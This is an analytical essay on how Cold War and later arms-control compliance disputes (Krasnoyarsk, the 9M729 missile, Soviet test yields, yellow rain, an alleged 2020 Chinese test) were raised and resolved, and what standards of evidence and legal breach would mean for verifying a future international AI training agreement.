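By the mid-1980s neither side expected much from the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC). The Reagan administration blamed Soviet cheating. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, told the Los Angeles Times: "The SCC is a technical forum to deal with ambiguities. The problem is violations." Perle thought the Carter administration had resolved its concerns only by accepting what the Soviets had done. In the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, Reagan says he offered the Soviets extra time in June 1985 to correct their conduct and found in May 1986 that they had made no real progress.

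The other reading is that the accusers were at fault. *Arms Control Discourse*, a thesis with a chapter on the commission in Reagan's first term, says the administration heavily downplayed the commission while public charges of cheating made useful talks harder. Buchheim had foreseen this problem in 1979, when he told senators that Soviet officials would put up with hearing the word "cheating" in a private meeting but not "out in the street". Podvig and Woolf point out that the charge about Krasnoyarsk also helped the administration answer critics of the Strategic Defense Initiative, which gave the Soviets a reason to doubt its motives.

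Both readings fit part of the record. The Soviets planned and began the radar before Reagan took office, so his accusations can't have caused the violation. They then spent years defending it with an explanation that at least some of them knew to be false, and no commission could have done much about such a defense. But the American government, in its instructions for 1988, called a second session of the commission that year unnecessary, although the agreement that created the commission required at least two. Since the United States had stopped using the commission, it can't fairly cite the lack of results as proof that the commission didn't work.

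In June 1985, during the worst of the quarrel over Krasnoyarsk, the two sides in the commission reached a common understanding about operating air-defence equipment and missile defences at the same time, which had caused suspicion for years. The understanding covered only periods when missiles were in flight, and the Americans later complained about other cases. Still, it suggests that the commission could solve limited technical problems even then.

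Publishing accusations without acting on them may have been the worst approach. The Los Angeles Times reported that the administration's charges led some conservatives to ask why the United States was negotiating with cheats. Yet Kenneth Adelman, who ran the US arms-control agency, said Soviet noncompliance had not yet harmed American security.

### A violation that both sides accommodated

Private consultation can also work too well. START, in force from 1994 to 2009, barred either side from adding warheads to an existing type of missile. A country could avoid this rule by introducing a new type, but only if it differed substantially from the old one.

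In 2007 Russia tested its Topol-M missile with several warheads instead of one and declared it a new type, the RS-24. The two missiles were essentially identical. Podvig and Woolf write that this would normally count as a violation, and arguably a militarily significant one, because it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads it could not otherwise have deployed. But the United States apparently decided not to pursue it.

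START's commission found a way to make the RS-24 missile comply on paper. Inspectors had to be able to tell the two missile types apart, so Russia agreed to attach a red box to the front of the RS-24's container and to mark its launcher. Both governments seem to have understood that the compliance was only formal.

The episode shows that the number of public disputes is a poor measure of how well a commission works. Two governments that want an agreement to survive may redefine its terms so that a breach no longer counts as one. This could be sensible when the rule is outdated or the harm is small. In an AI agreement, however, two governments might do the same to excuse each other's favourite projects, and so endanger everyone the limits were meant to protect.

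### The missile nobody could discuss in detail

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Its Special Verification Commission resembled the earlier body in Geneva, but the treaty also provided for on-site inspections. The inspections ended in 2001, ten years after the two sides destroyed their existing missiles. The commission did not meet between 2003 and 2016, according to Stefanovich.

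During that gap, the United States came to believe that Russia was testing a forbidden cruise missile. It raised its concerns privately in 2013 and published the accusation in 2014. The two governments first discussed the technical details in the commission in late 2016. The United States did not publicly identify the missile as the 9M729 until late 2017, or publicly describe the alleged violation until November 2018.

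The accusation depended on combining two sets of tests. The United States believed that Russia had first fired the missile more than 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for a missile meant for ships or aircraft. It believed Russia had then fired the same missile over shorter distances from a mobile ground launcher, which the treaty allowed for a short-range missile. If the missile was the same, Russia had developed a forbidden weapon through tests that were each permitted on their own. Russia apparently replied that the missile fired from the fixed launcher was not the 9M729.

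Podvig and Woolf write that the Americans by all indications had convincing evidence that the missiles were identical, but never released it to Russia or the public. The Americans shared it with some NATO allies, who supported their conclusion. Stefanovich accepts that the Americans may have been protecting intelligence sources, but notes that intelligence is sometimes mistaken or politically motivated.

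Russia had complaints of its own:

| Russian complaint | First raised | Why Russia objected |
|---|---|---|
| Target missiles for testing US defences | 1999 | They flew like banned missiles and might become weapons |
| Armed drones | Early 2000s | They arguably met the treaty's definition of a ground-launched cruise missile |
| Mk-41 launchers at land-based missile-defence sites | Before the treaty's collapse | The US Navy used the same launcher for cruise missiles at sea |

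The United States denied that any of these broke the treaty. Stefanovich's dates show that two of the complaints were not invented in response to the 9M729 affair. He also points out that the United States fired a cruise missile from a land-based Mk-41-type launcher almost immediately after the treaty ended. This made Russia's worry about what the launcher could do look reasonable, but it did not prove that the launchers already installed in Europe were ready to fire cruise missiles.

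In January 2019 Russia displayed the container and launcher of its 9M729 missile near Moscow for journalists and foreign military officers, and said the missile had a maximum range of 480 kilometres. The United States refused to attend, arguing that looking at a stationary missile could not establish how far it flew. The objection was fair, because range depends on factors such as fuel and engine performance. The display also did not show whether the missile on view was the one from the earlier tests. A useful inspection would have had to compare the two, which might have forced Russia to expose its designs and the United States to reveal how it had followed the tests.

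Russia also had little room to correct the problem quietly, because the Obama administration apparently made serious talks conditional on Russia admitting the violation, even an unintended one, and promising to fix it. Russia denied any violation and said it didn't know exactly what it was accused of, so it would have found that condition hard to accept. The Trump administration found Russia in material breach of the INF Treaty in December 2018, gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019 and let the treaty end six months later.

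Earlier disclosure might not have saved the INF Treaty. Some Russian statements had suggested an interest in reforming or abandoning it, though Stefanovich says this was never official policy. Donald Trump's administration was also sceptical of arms control. Both governments therefore had doubts about the treaty when they argued over the 9M729, and only one of them would discuss the test data, and only in part. During the Krasnoyarsk dispute, both governments had wanted a larger deal, and they were arguing about a building anyone could see.

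### When one side stops attending

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, took effect in 2011. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Its Bilateral Consultative Commission had to meet at least twice a year unless the two sides agreed otherwise.

For years the commission kept a serious dispute under control. The United States had converted some submarine launch tubes and bombers so that they no longer counted towards the limits. Russia said it could not confirm that the changes were irreversible, and the United States disagreed. Inspections and data exchanges continued, so the complaint remained one of many items on the commission's agenda.

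The process broke down over a separate dispute. The United States and Russia paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume, arguing that Western sanctions and travel restrictions would keep its inspectors from working in the United States. The commission was due to discuss this in Cairo that November, but Russia called off the meeting shortly before it was to begin. In January 2023 the United States declared Russia in breach for refusing both the inspections and the meeting.

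The United States could prove both refusals without secret intelligence, so this finding was much easier to defend than the one about the 9M729 missile. It still did not bring Russia back into compliance. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia promised to keep to the treaty's limits on weapons, while the United States called the suspension legally invalid and began withholding its own data in response. The treaty expired in February 2026.

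The suspension made it harder for the Americans to check the promise Russia had left in place. Satellites can be used to count silos and bombers, but they can't show how many warheads are inside a missile. Without inspections, each government had less evidence to show that a suspicion about the other was a false alarm. It also no longer had the commission as a routine place to ask questions.

### When private consultation worked

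Podvig and Woolf conclude that the main condition for success is both parties' commitment to arms control. This is plausible but hard to test, because it is tempting to infer commitment from the outcome. The Soviet paper of 1987 is valuable because it records what officials wanted before anyone knew how the dispute would end. They wanted to keep the ABM Treaty, and two years later their government gave up an expensive radar. Other conditions also varied between the cases:

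| Dispute | Did both sides accept the basic facts? | Could the accused put it right without confessing? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet control silos | Eventually | Nothing needed correcting | US accepted the explanation |
| Minuteman shelters | Yes | Yes | US stopped using them |
| SA-5 radar | Partly | Yes | Soviet tracking stopped |
| Krasnoyarsk | Yes | Possibly, but only by demolition | Soviets agreed to dismantle it after six years |
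| RS-24 | Yes | Yes | Both sides accepted a red box |
| 9M729 | No | Apparently not | US left the treaty |
| New START inspections | Yes | Yes, by letting inspectors return | Russia suspended participation |

Agreement on the facts helped, but it was not sufficient. Russia and the United States both knew that inspections had stopped under New START, and the treaty failed anyway. A dispute could also end without complete agreement, as the SA-5 dispute did while the radar's purpose was still unknown. The accuser had to say enough for the accused to know what to explain or stop. Graybeal said he knew of no case in which protecting intelligence sources had kept the United States from making its complaint in the commission. The 9M729 dispute suggests that disclosing enough is much harder when the evidence is a secret record of a flight rather than a large object on the ground.

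The chance to correct a problem quietly seems to have mattered more than a finding of guilt. The United States shrank its shelters and the Soviets removed their net, while each denied any breach. This approach is attractive for AI because a developer could change how it logs its work, or pause a doubtful training run, without admitting to cheating. But pausing a run does not undo the training already done, whereas the Soviets could give up their radar before it had provided a missile defence.

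Privacy has a mixed record. It helped in the 1970s, when officials could ask about silos without a public quarrel, but it also allowed the dubious bargain over the RS-24. Krasnoyarsk was a public scandal for five years and still ended in compliance, so public accusation does not always prevent a resolution. It probably does make it harder to give way, as Karpov's plea in Geneva suggests.

These commissions could also spend years on a dispute, because satellites usually found a suspicious object while it was still under construction, and each side already had enough weapons to deter the other if the suspicion proved true. The United States spent four years on the silos and six on the radar. Governments that fear that a rival could gain a decisive lead from one secret AI project would have neither advantage, so they would need to agree in advance how long a private inquiry may last and what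 must stop in the meantime.

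## What happened when scientists disagreed about the evidence?

The disputes in the consultative commissions were mostly about what governments had built and what their treaties meant. In four other disputes, the accusation depended on how scientists interpreted a measurement, such as the size of a seismic wave or the chemistry of a yellow spot on a leaf. Experts outside the accusing government challenged each interpretation, and the outcomes differed widely.

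### Soviet tests and the 150-kiloton limit

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons (the force of 150,000 tonnes of TNT). The US Senate did not approve it, but both governments said they would keep to the limit from 1976. In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation", but conceded that the evidence was ambiguous. While Washington argued about whether the Soviet Union had cheated, the treaty stayed in "Senate limbo", as Michael Krepon put it in a post listed in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*.

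American analysts couldn't measure the explosions directly. They estimated each yield from the magnitude of the seismic waves that reached stations abroad, using a formula that depends on the rock at the test site. The seismologist John Murphy derived one formula for Nevada, where the Americans tested, and another for the main Soviet site in eastern Kazakhstan:

Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

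Kazakhstan: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The choice of formula makes a large difference to the answer.

| Magnitude of a Soviet test | Yield by the Nevada formula | Yield by the Kazakhstan formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7 | 158 kilotons | 46 kilotons |
| 5.9 | 278 kilotons | 86 kilotons |
| 6.1 | 491 kilotons | 158 kilotons |

The upper mantle under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of a seismic wave's energy. Eastern Kazakhstan sits on old, cold rock that passes the wave on with little loss. A Soviet test therefore looked bigger from a distance than an American test of the same yield.

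American analysts knew this and subtracted a correction, but they disagreed about how large it should be. An error of only 0.2 in magnitude changes the estimated yield by a factor of about 1.8. Data from more Soviet tests couldn't resolve the disagreement, because the same error inflated every estimate.

Sykes and Cifuentes (1984), two seismologists at Columbia University, found a way around the problem in *Yields of Soviet Underground Nuclear Explosions from Seismic Surface Waves*. They calibrated the waves that pass through the Earth's interior against surface waves, which the hot mantle weakens much less. The seven largest Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982 turned out to have nearly identical yields, close to 150 kilotons. One would expect this pattern if the Soviet government was testing up to a 150-kiloton limit but not exceeding it.

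In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The Soviets made the American scientists switch the stations off during nuclear tests, but the scientists could still use them to measure how well the local rock carried seismic waves. The CIA lowered its estimates of Soviet yields that year. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with compliance.

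The Reagan administration still wanted a measurement at the test site, and the two governments arranged one in the Joint Verification Experiment. On 17 August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada, and on 14 September American scientists measured a Soviet test in Kazakhstan. The American method used a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the speed at which the cable shortened gave the yield without any assumption about the mantle. Seismic stations recorded the same explosions, so each side now had both a seismic magnitude and an independently measured yield for a test at the other's site. The governments also exchanged the yields of five earlier tests at each site.

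In June 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a new protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty that allowed on-site yield measurements for tests planned above 50 kilotons. The Senate approved the treaty 98–0 that September, and it took effect in December, nearly seven years after the United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of likely violations. Both sides had kept observing the treaty's limit, but the false alarm had helped delay ratification.

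The experiment solved a political problem as much as a scientific one. Seismologists had most of the answer by 1984, but the US government had said the Soviets were probably cheating, and it could accept measurements from its own instruments more easily than its critics' calculations.

### Yellow rain

On 13 September 1981 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, announced physical evidence that the Soviet Union's allies were using toxin weapons in Southeast Asia. Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance, followed by bleeding, vomiting and deaths. A leaf and stem from Cambodia contained high levels of trichothecenes, poisons made by fungi. In 1982 the State Department attributed more than 6,000 deaths in Laos alone to chemical and toxin attacks. If the accusations were true, the Soviet Union had broken the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans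 toxin weapons but has no inspectors.

The yellow spots in the samples were full of pollen, and American officials suggested that the Soviets had mixed it with the toxin on purpose. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and Thomas Seeley, who studied bees, proposed a simpler explanation, that the spots were bee droppings. Asian honeybees leave the nest in large numbers to defecate, flying too high for people below to notice them easily. The spots matched their droppings in size and colour, and the pollen grains had lost their protein, as they would in a bee's gut. In 1984 Meselson and Seeley went to Thailand and were caught in a shower of bee droppings. They set out the case with Joan Nowicke and other colleagues in *Yellow Rain* (1985), an article in Scientific American.

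Bee droppings explained the spots but not the trichothecene toxins reported in some samples. Very few laboratories could find these toxins, and most of the positive results came from one at the University of Minnesota. The US Army's chemists and Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down tested dozens of samples and found no trichothecenes. Fungi also produce the toxins naturally on crops, and the early investigators had collected few comparison samples from places without reported attacks.

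The testimony also weakened when a team from the State and Defense departments interviewed refugees again between 1983 and 1985. Drawing on the team's declassified reports, Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson wrote in *Yellow Rain: The Story Collapses* (1987) that the team had been unable to corroborate the earlier accounts. Some people who had described attacks turned out to be repeating what they had heard from others.

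Most scientists who have studied the case now think the yellow material was bee droppings. It is less clear what happened to the Hmong. Many were fleeing a war, and the bee theory does not rule out attacks with some other chemical. A UN expert group reported in 1982 that it could neither prove the allegations nor dismiss the circumstantial evidence for some of them. Katz and Singer (2007), in *Can an Attribution Assessment Be Made for Yellow Rain?*, argued from the pattern of reports that attacks had probably taken place. The United States has not formally withdrawn the charge in the 45 years since it was made.

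The convention survived, perhaps because it required so little of its members. The affair helped produce one useful reform. In December 1982 the UN General Assembly asked the secretary-general to set up a procedure for investigating reports of chemical and biological attacks, so that later accusers would have somewhere to submit their samples.

Although the Soviet Union was cleared of this charge, it was running a huge secret biological weapons programme throughout the dispute, as Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Meselson had also found it plausible that contaminated meat caused a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, as the Soviet government claimed. After the Cold War, Russia let in a team led by Meselson, which found that the victims had been downwind of a military laboratory. The same independent expert was probably right about one alarm and wrong about the other, and access to the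 site allowed him to correct his mistake.

### The event near Novaya Zemlya

On 16 August 1997, seismic stations in northern Europe recorded an event of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. Less than a year earlier, Russia had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions. American intelligence had seen activity at the site around that date, and officials told reporters at the end of the month that they suspected a test, but Russia denied it.

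The coincidence made the suspicion reasonable, but the suspicion didn't last once seismologists had located the event under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the test site. A smaller event followed from about the same place roughly four hours later, as an aftershock might. Richards and Kim used openly available recordings to argue in *Testing the Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (Nature, October 1997) that the waves looked like those of an earthquake.

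The CIA asked a panel of outside experts to review the evidence. In early November the US government announced that the event was not nuclear and was almost certainly unrelated to the activity on the islands. It did not say whether the cause was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion at sea, and it did not need to, because neither would have broken the treaty.

The dispute lasted about eleven weeks and came at a sensitive time, since President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate that September. The Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, after opponents argued, among other things, that small tests could escape detection. The 1997 alarm can't have helped the treaty's chances, though nobody can show that it changed a vote.

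### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

The latest case is still open. On 6 February 2026 the US under secretary of state Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out secret nuclear tests, one of them on 22 June 2020. In *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, DiNanno (2026) also accused China of preparing tests with yields "in the hundreds of tons" and of hiding its activities by decoupling, or setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the seismic waves. He offered no data. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations under the CTBT. A 2019 State Department report had expressed only "concerns".

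Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty's organisation, answered the same day in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026). He said that its sensors had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test on the day of the alleged test, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this. On 11 February, China's foreign ministry called the charge "completely groundless" and accused Washington of inventing a pretext to resume its own testing. President Trump had announced the previous October that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries.

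On 17 February the assistant secretary of state Christopher Yeaw gave a time of 09:18 GMT and a magnitude of about 2.75. With a specific time to check, Floyd (2026) could give more detail than before. The network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. Their estimated positions are about 60 kilometres apart. Both were far below 500 tonnes of TNT, the smallest test that the network can reliably identify, and nobody could assess their cause with confidence from this data alone. This is compatible with the earlier statement, but a reader who saw only that one might have thought there was no signal at all.

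Yeaw presented more of the American case in Geneva on 23 February. Newsday reported that a station in Kazakhstan recorded the signal, that Yeaw called it a "probable explosion" after comparing it with past explosions and earthquakes, and that the waves were not typical of mining. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR had already examined the signal independently. As Liang recounts, it found that the compressional waves were strong relative to the shear waves. Explosions tend to produce this pattern, but natural earthquakes can too, especially when only one station has good data. NORSAR's Ben Dando said in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* that there was no "really strong conclusive evidence" either way.

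The American account is physically possible. Murphy's Kazakhstan formula gives a yield of about 5 tonnes of TNT for magnitude 2.75, though this is well below the yields it was made for. A US National Academies report that Liang cites found that decoupling had reduced the apparent yield by a factor of up to 70 in salt and would reduce it by a factor of perhaps 20 to 40 in hard rock, which China has used at its Lop Nur test site. An apparent yield of 5 tonnes would then fit a decoupled explosion of 100 to 200 tonnes, but it would also fit 5 tonnes of ordinary explosive or a small earthquake. If the Nevada formula suited Lop Nur better, the apparent yield would be about 36 tonnes and the actual yield of a decoupled explosion over 700.

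Small events are common in the region too. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the network's recordings again for weak signals resembling past events. The search covered three days because news reports gave a date without a time zone. It found 30 events in an area several hundred kilometres across, 20 of them between 06:00 and 15:00 GMT, and Kitov thinks most came from mining and other industry. The organisation's bulletin listed only one event for the area in those three days. Kitov's list was generated automatically and no analyst has reviewed it, and the study does not single out the signal at 09:18. Still, it suggests that a faint signal in the middle of that day is weak evidence of anything unusual. The screening software described earlier excludes events below magnitude 3.5.

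Other kinds of evidence have not helped much. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found nothing conclusive for or against the charge. Radioactive gas would be much stronger evidence. Kitov notes that vaporised material from a blast in hard rock may leak out through cracks and reveal the test, however weak its seismic signal. But the public American case, as reported, rests on seismic waves.

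The treaty has procedures for this situation. Floyd explained in a speech to the same conference (*Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, 2026) that its drafters never meant the sensors to work alone, and had added consultations and on-site inspections for events too small to identify from a distance. None of these can formally begin until the treaty enters into force. Nine of the 44 countries whose ratification it needs have not ratified it, including the United States and China, so each of these two governments has helped to block the inspection that might prove it right.

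By autumn the United States and China were quietly discussing China's arsenal and suspected nuclear tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). In October CNN reported that officials had talked about visiting each other's nuclear laboratories, an idea China had raised first, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). The talks were informal and also touched on test sites, the Chinese outlet Guancha wrote in *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026). AFSA's *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy* describes a precedent, in which the Chinese physicist Yang Fujia arranged for American weapons scientists and intelligence staff to see nearly all of China's nuclear weapon facilities, including Lop Nur.

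On 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives underground to get better at detecting small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, described the experiment as an imitation of a decoupled test. The Americans should learn a good deal about decoupling from it, but they would be applying a result from American rock to a Chinese test site, which is the step that went wrong in the 1980s.

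By early October, eight months after DiNanno's speech, the two governments had not resolved the charge. The CTBT was not in force, so any damage will be to the informal restraint that has kept both countries from openly testing since the 1990s.

### Why some charges were easier to correct

| | Soviet yields | Yellow rain | Novaya Zemlya | Lop Nur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could outsiders get the data? | Mostly | Some samples | Yes | Partly, from few stations |
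| Did outside experts test the claim? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, without a clear answer |
| Did the two sides measure together? | Yes, in 1988 | No | No | Not so far |
| How could the accuser back down? | A new protocol | It never did | A review by outside experts | Unclear |
| Time from charge to resolution | Nearly 7 years | None after 45 years | About 11 weeks | None after 8 months (October 2026) |

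Open data did the most to settle disputes quickly. Anyone with recordings from a few northern stations could work out that the 1997 event was at sea, and secret intelligence about the islands could not outweigh that. Open data helped much less with the 2020 event, because the signal was too faint for experts to identify even when they had access to it. Yeaw complained that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its Nevada site. More stations would probably do more to prevent the next dispute than further analysis of this signal.

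Independent experts were useful partly because they worked in other fields. Government chemists looking for a weapon had little reason to think about bees. But experts need samples and some personal safety. *US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months* (Valerio and McCarthy, 2026) cites supporters and a US senator who say China has held Youlin Chen, an American seismologist who has studied underground nuclear tests, on spying charges since November 2024. Whether or not the charges are true, his detention may discourage other seismologists from working on Lop Nur with Chinese colleagues.

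Joint measurement was slow to arrange, but it was the only remedy here that changed what both governments accepted about the instruments. It worked because the disagreement was about one unknown, the effect of the rock, which they could measure at an agreed time and place. It would not have helped with yellow rain, because the alleged attacks were over and the dispute was about whether they had happened.

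The accuser's pride mattered throughout. In 1997 officials had voiced a suspicion without making a formal finding, and an outside panel gave them a respectable reason to drop it. Haig, by contrast, had accused the Soviet bloc in a major speech, and the State Department had then alleged thousands of deaths. Withdrawing the accusation would have meant telling the refugees, among others, that the United States no longer believed them.

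### What AI evidence could have

Seismic waves cross borders, so scientists can use a station in Norway to check a claim about Russia. Very little of what an AI chip does can be detected from outside the building. Outsiders can buy satellite pictures of data centres, estimate their power supply and test any model that a developer releases. These methods might reveal a large, undeclared site, but not what its chips were computing at a particular time. A public network that could identify a false accusation in eleven weeks is therefore unlikely, at least for disputes about training runs.

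An archive is more realistic. Scientists could re-examine the 2020 signal six years later because somebody had kept the recording, whereas AI developers may delete their logs within days. A treaty that made them keep the logs could also have them give the verifier a short digital fingerprint of each day's file. If a suspicion arose, inspectors could open the file and use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had changed it since. (It wouldn't prove that the file was honest in the first place.)

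Outside experts could work on confidential data under strict terms, as METR did at Anthropic, though METR's evaluators still could not agree on a single figure. As an extra precaution, suggested by the yellow rain dispute, two teams could separately analyse the same readings, mixed with readings from sites where both governments already know what the chips were doing. If a team reported secret training at a site known to have had none, its error would be clear before anyone made an accusation.

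Joint measurement looks like the best fit for AI agreements. In the earlier example, the verifier assumed 50% utilisation and so suspected an honest developer whose chips reached 40%. This was much the same mistake as the analysts made when they undercorrected for Kazakh rock. Two governments could each host a cluster, run the same public model on it, and record the result with both sides' instruments. This would reveal few secrets because the model is already public. They should also record everyday inference, scientific simulations and a few deliberate breakdowns, to calibrate the instruments against innocent activity.

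Calibration would be harder than it was in 1988 because AI developers keep changing their chips and software, while rock stays the same for millions of years. Each calibration would soon be out of date. A developer could also make its chips run slowly during the calibration to make room for a hidden run, as described earlier. The verifier would need to bring its own well-optimised software, or at least check that the host's was not unusually inefficient.

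Confidentiality can make an accusation easier or harder to withdraw. A government that has raised a suspicion only in private can drop it without embarrassment. But if the accusation leaks, the evidence that clears the accused may be as secret as the evidence against it, leaving nothing like the map of the Kara Sea to show the public.

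## How much evidence should a finding of breach need, and who should decide?

A government can accuse another of cheating without proving it to anyone, as the United States did over the alleged Chinese test. But the accuser can lawfully stop complying with a treaty in response only if the other party has committed a material breach, and somebody has to judge whether the evidence shows one.

### What the law allows after a breach

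The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets the general rules. Under Article 60, a party commits a material breach if it repudiates a treaty in a way the convention doesn't permit, or violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose.

Whether a breach is material depends on how important the violated rule is, and lawyers disagree about whether a trivial violation of an essential rule is enough. In an AI treaty, the cap on training would surely be essential. A laboratory that exceeded it by 3% after a crashed run might therefore put its government in material breach, while a government that filed its paperwork late for years might not be. Inspection rules can be essential too. In 1991 the UN Security Council called Iraq's failure to cooperate with weapons inspectors a material breach of the resolution that set the terms of the Gulf War ceasefire.

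If one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other can suspend or end all or part of the treaty. If there are more parties, all the others must agree to end it. But one state can suspend the treaty for itself if a breach by any party "radically changes the position of every party". Disarmament treaties are the usual example, and a treaty limiting frontier AI would probably be another. A government that mistook a false alarm for a breach could then stop complying with its obligations to every other party, and believe it was acting legally.

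Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not specify who decides whether a breach occurred. Under Article 65, the accuser must give written notice with its reasons and normally wait three months. If the accused objects, the two have a year to settle the matter, after which either can ask for conciliation. Appointing the panel can take four months, and the panel then has twelve months to write a nonbinding report. The whole process could last about two and a half years, long enough for several forbidden training runs. It might not apply between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, because the United States never ratified the convention and China rejected the article on conciliation when it joined.

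Waiting also carries a legal risk. Under Article 45, a state can lose the right to invoke a breach if it learns the facts and then acts as though the treaty should continue. A government that spends a year quietly asking for explanations might later be told that it had accepted the situation. An AI treaty could remove this risk with one sentence stating that consultation waives no rights, because a treaty's own rules on breach take precedence over Article 60.

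States can also respond without suspending the whole treaty. In the dispute over New START inspections, the United States answered Russia in 2023 with countermeasures, which the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) describes as proportionate, reversible and announced in advance. Washington withheld data, notifications and missile-test measurements and stopped admitting Russian inspectors, but it kept to the treaty's limits on weapons. Keeping the limits in place is a good model for AI agreements, but withholding data is a poor one because it makes the next suspicion harder to clear up.

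Many arms-control treaties also have a withdrawal clause. The INF Treaty let a party leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. The United States could therefore leave without proving to a court or an inspector that Russia's 9M729 missile violated the treaty. A demanding standard of proof does little to protect an agreement if a party can leave without meeting it.

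### How sure judges have to be

In its first contested case, the International Court of Justice (1949) decided whether Albania was responsible for mines that had damaged two British destroyers in the Corfu Channel in October 1946. Britain made three claims, and the judges assessed the evidence for each separately.

| British claim | Main evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Albania laid the mines | Almost none, and Albania had no navy | Rejected |
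| Albania colluded with Yugoslavia, whose ships laid them | A naval officer had seen mines loaded onto two Yugoslav ships | Not proved |
| Albania knew about the mines | Its coastal guards kept a close watch, and the mines lay as little as 500 metres from shore | Proved |

The judges sent two experts of their own to the Yugoslav port to investigate the second claim, but concluded that a charge of "such exceptional gravity" needed more certainty than Britain's evidence provided.

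The judges' ruling on the third claim is the most useful for AI. They held that a government doesn't necessarily know about everything that happens on its territory, and that controlling the territory does not shift the burden of proof. But because that control keeps the victim from collecting direct evidence, the victim may rely more freely on inference, provided the inferences leave "no room for reasonable doubt". In this case, laying the mines would have taken at least two hours in plain view of Albanian lookout posts. Albania had also protested loudly about the British minesweepers but never about the mines, and it held no inquiry.

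A forbidden training run would raise the same problem, since the accuser can't walk into the data centre. The building's location alone would not show that the government knew. If the government had supplied the power, posted guards, watched every other developer closely and never investigated this one, an accuser could build a case much like Britain's. (Winning it is another matter. Albania didn't settle the compensation until the 1990s.)

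The accuser fared worse in the International Court of Justice's *Oil Platforms* case (2003). The United States had destroyed Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988 after a missile hit one ship and a mine hit another, and it claimed self-defence. Iran was then at war with Iraq, and suggested that Iraq might have been responsible for both attacks.

The United States had to prove that Iran had attacked it, and it would lose if the evidence left the question open, so the judges did not have to choose between Iran and Iraq. For the missile, it offered satellite pictures that the judges found too unclear and a witness statement given ten years later. It also cited shipping publications that blamed Iran, but the judges warned that many reports can come from a single source. The evidence about the mine was better, because mines found nearby had serial numbers matching those of other Iranian mines.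 The judges called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

Applied to AI, that approach would often favour the accused. Chips bought by a known front company, near a site with unexplained power use, would be highly suggestive too, but not conclusive. The judgment also came about fifteen years after the attacks, too late to guide anyone's response to them.

The standard of proof can vary with the charge, as it did in the International Court of Justice's *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007). Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide during the war of the 1990s. For that accusation, and for attributing the killings to Serbia, the court required "fully conclusive" evidence. For the charge that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide, it required "a high level of certainty". The court found Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the massacre of more than 7,000 men at Srebrenica,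 but not for committing genocide.

A lesser charge can therefore succeed even when the most serious one cannot be proved. An AI treaty could allow for this by giving governments separate duties to prevent forbidden training, keep records and admit inspectors. Inspectors who could never show that a ministry ordered a secret training run might easily show that it had failed to preserve the logs.

In the Bosnian case, Serbia refused to hand over complete copies of some documents, and the judges declined to demand them, noting that Bosnia had plenty of other evidence. They gave most weight to facts that a war crimes tribunal had already established, because its judges had heard witnesses under cross-examination. Few AI disputes would have such a record, so missing documents would matter more and should worry AI negotiators.

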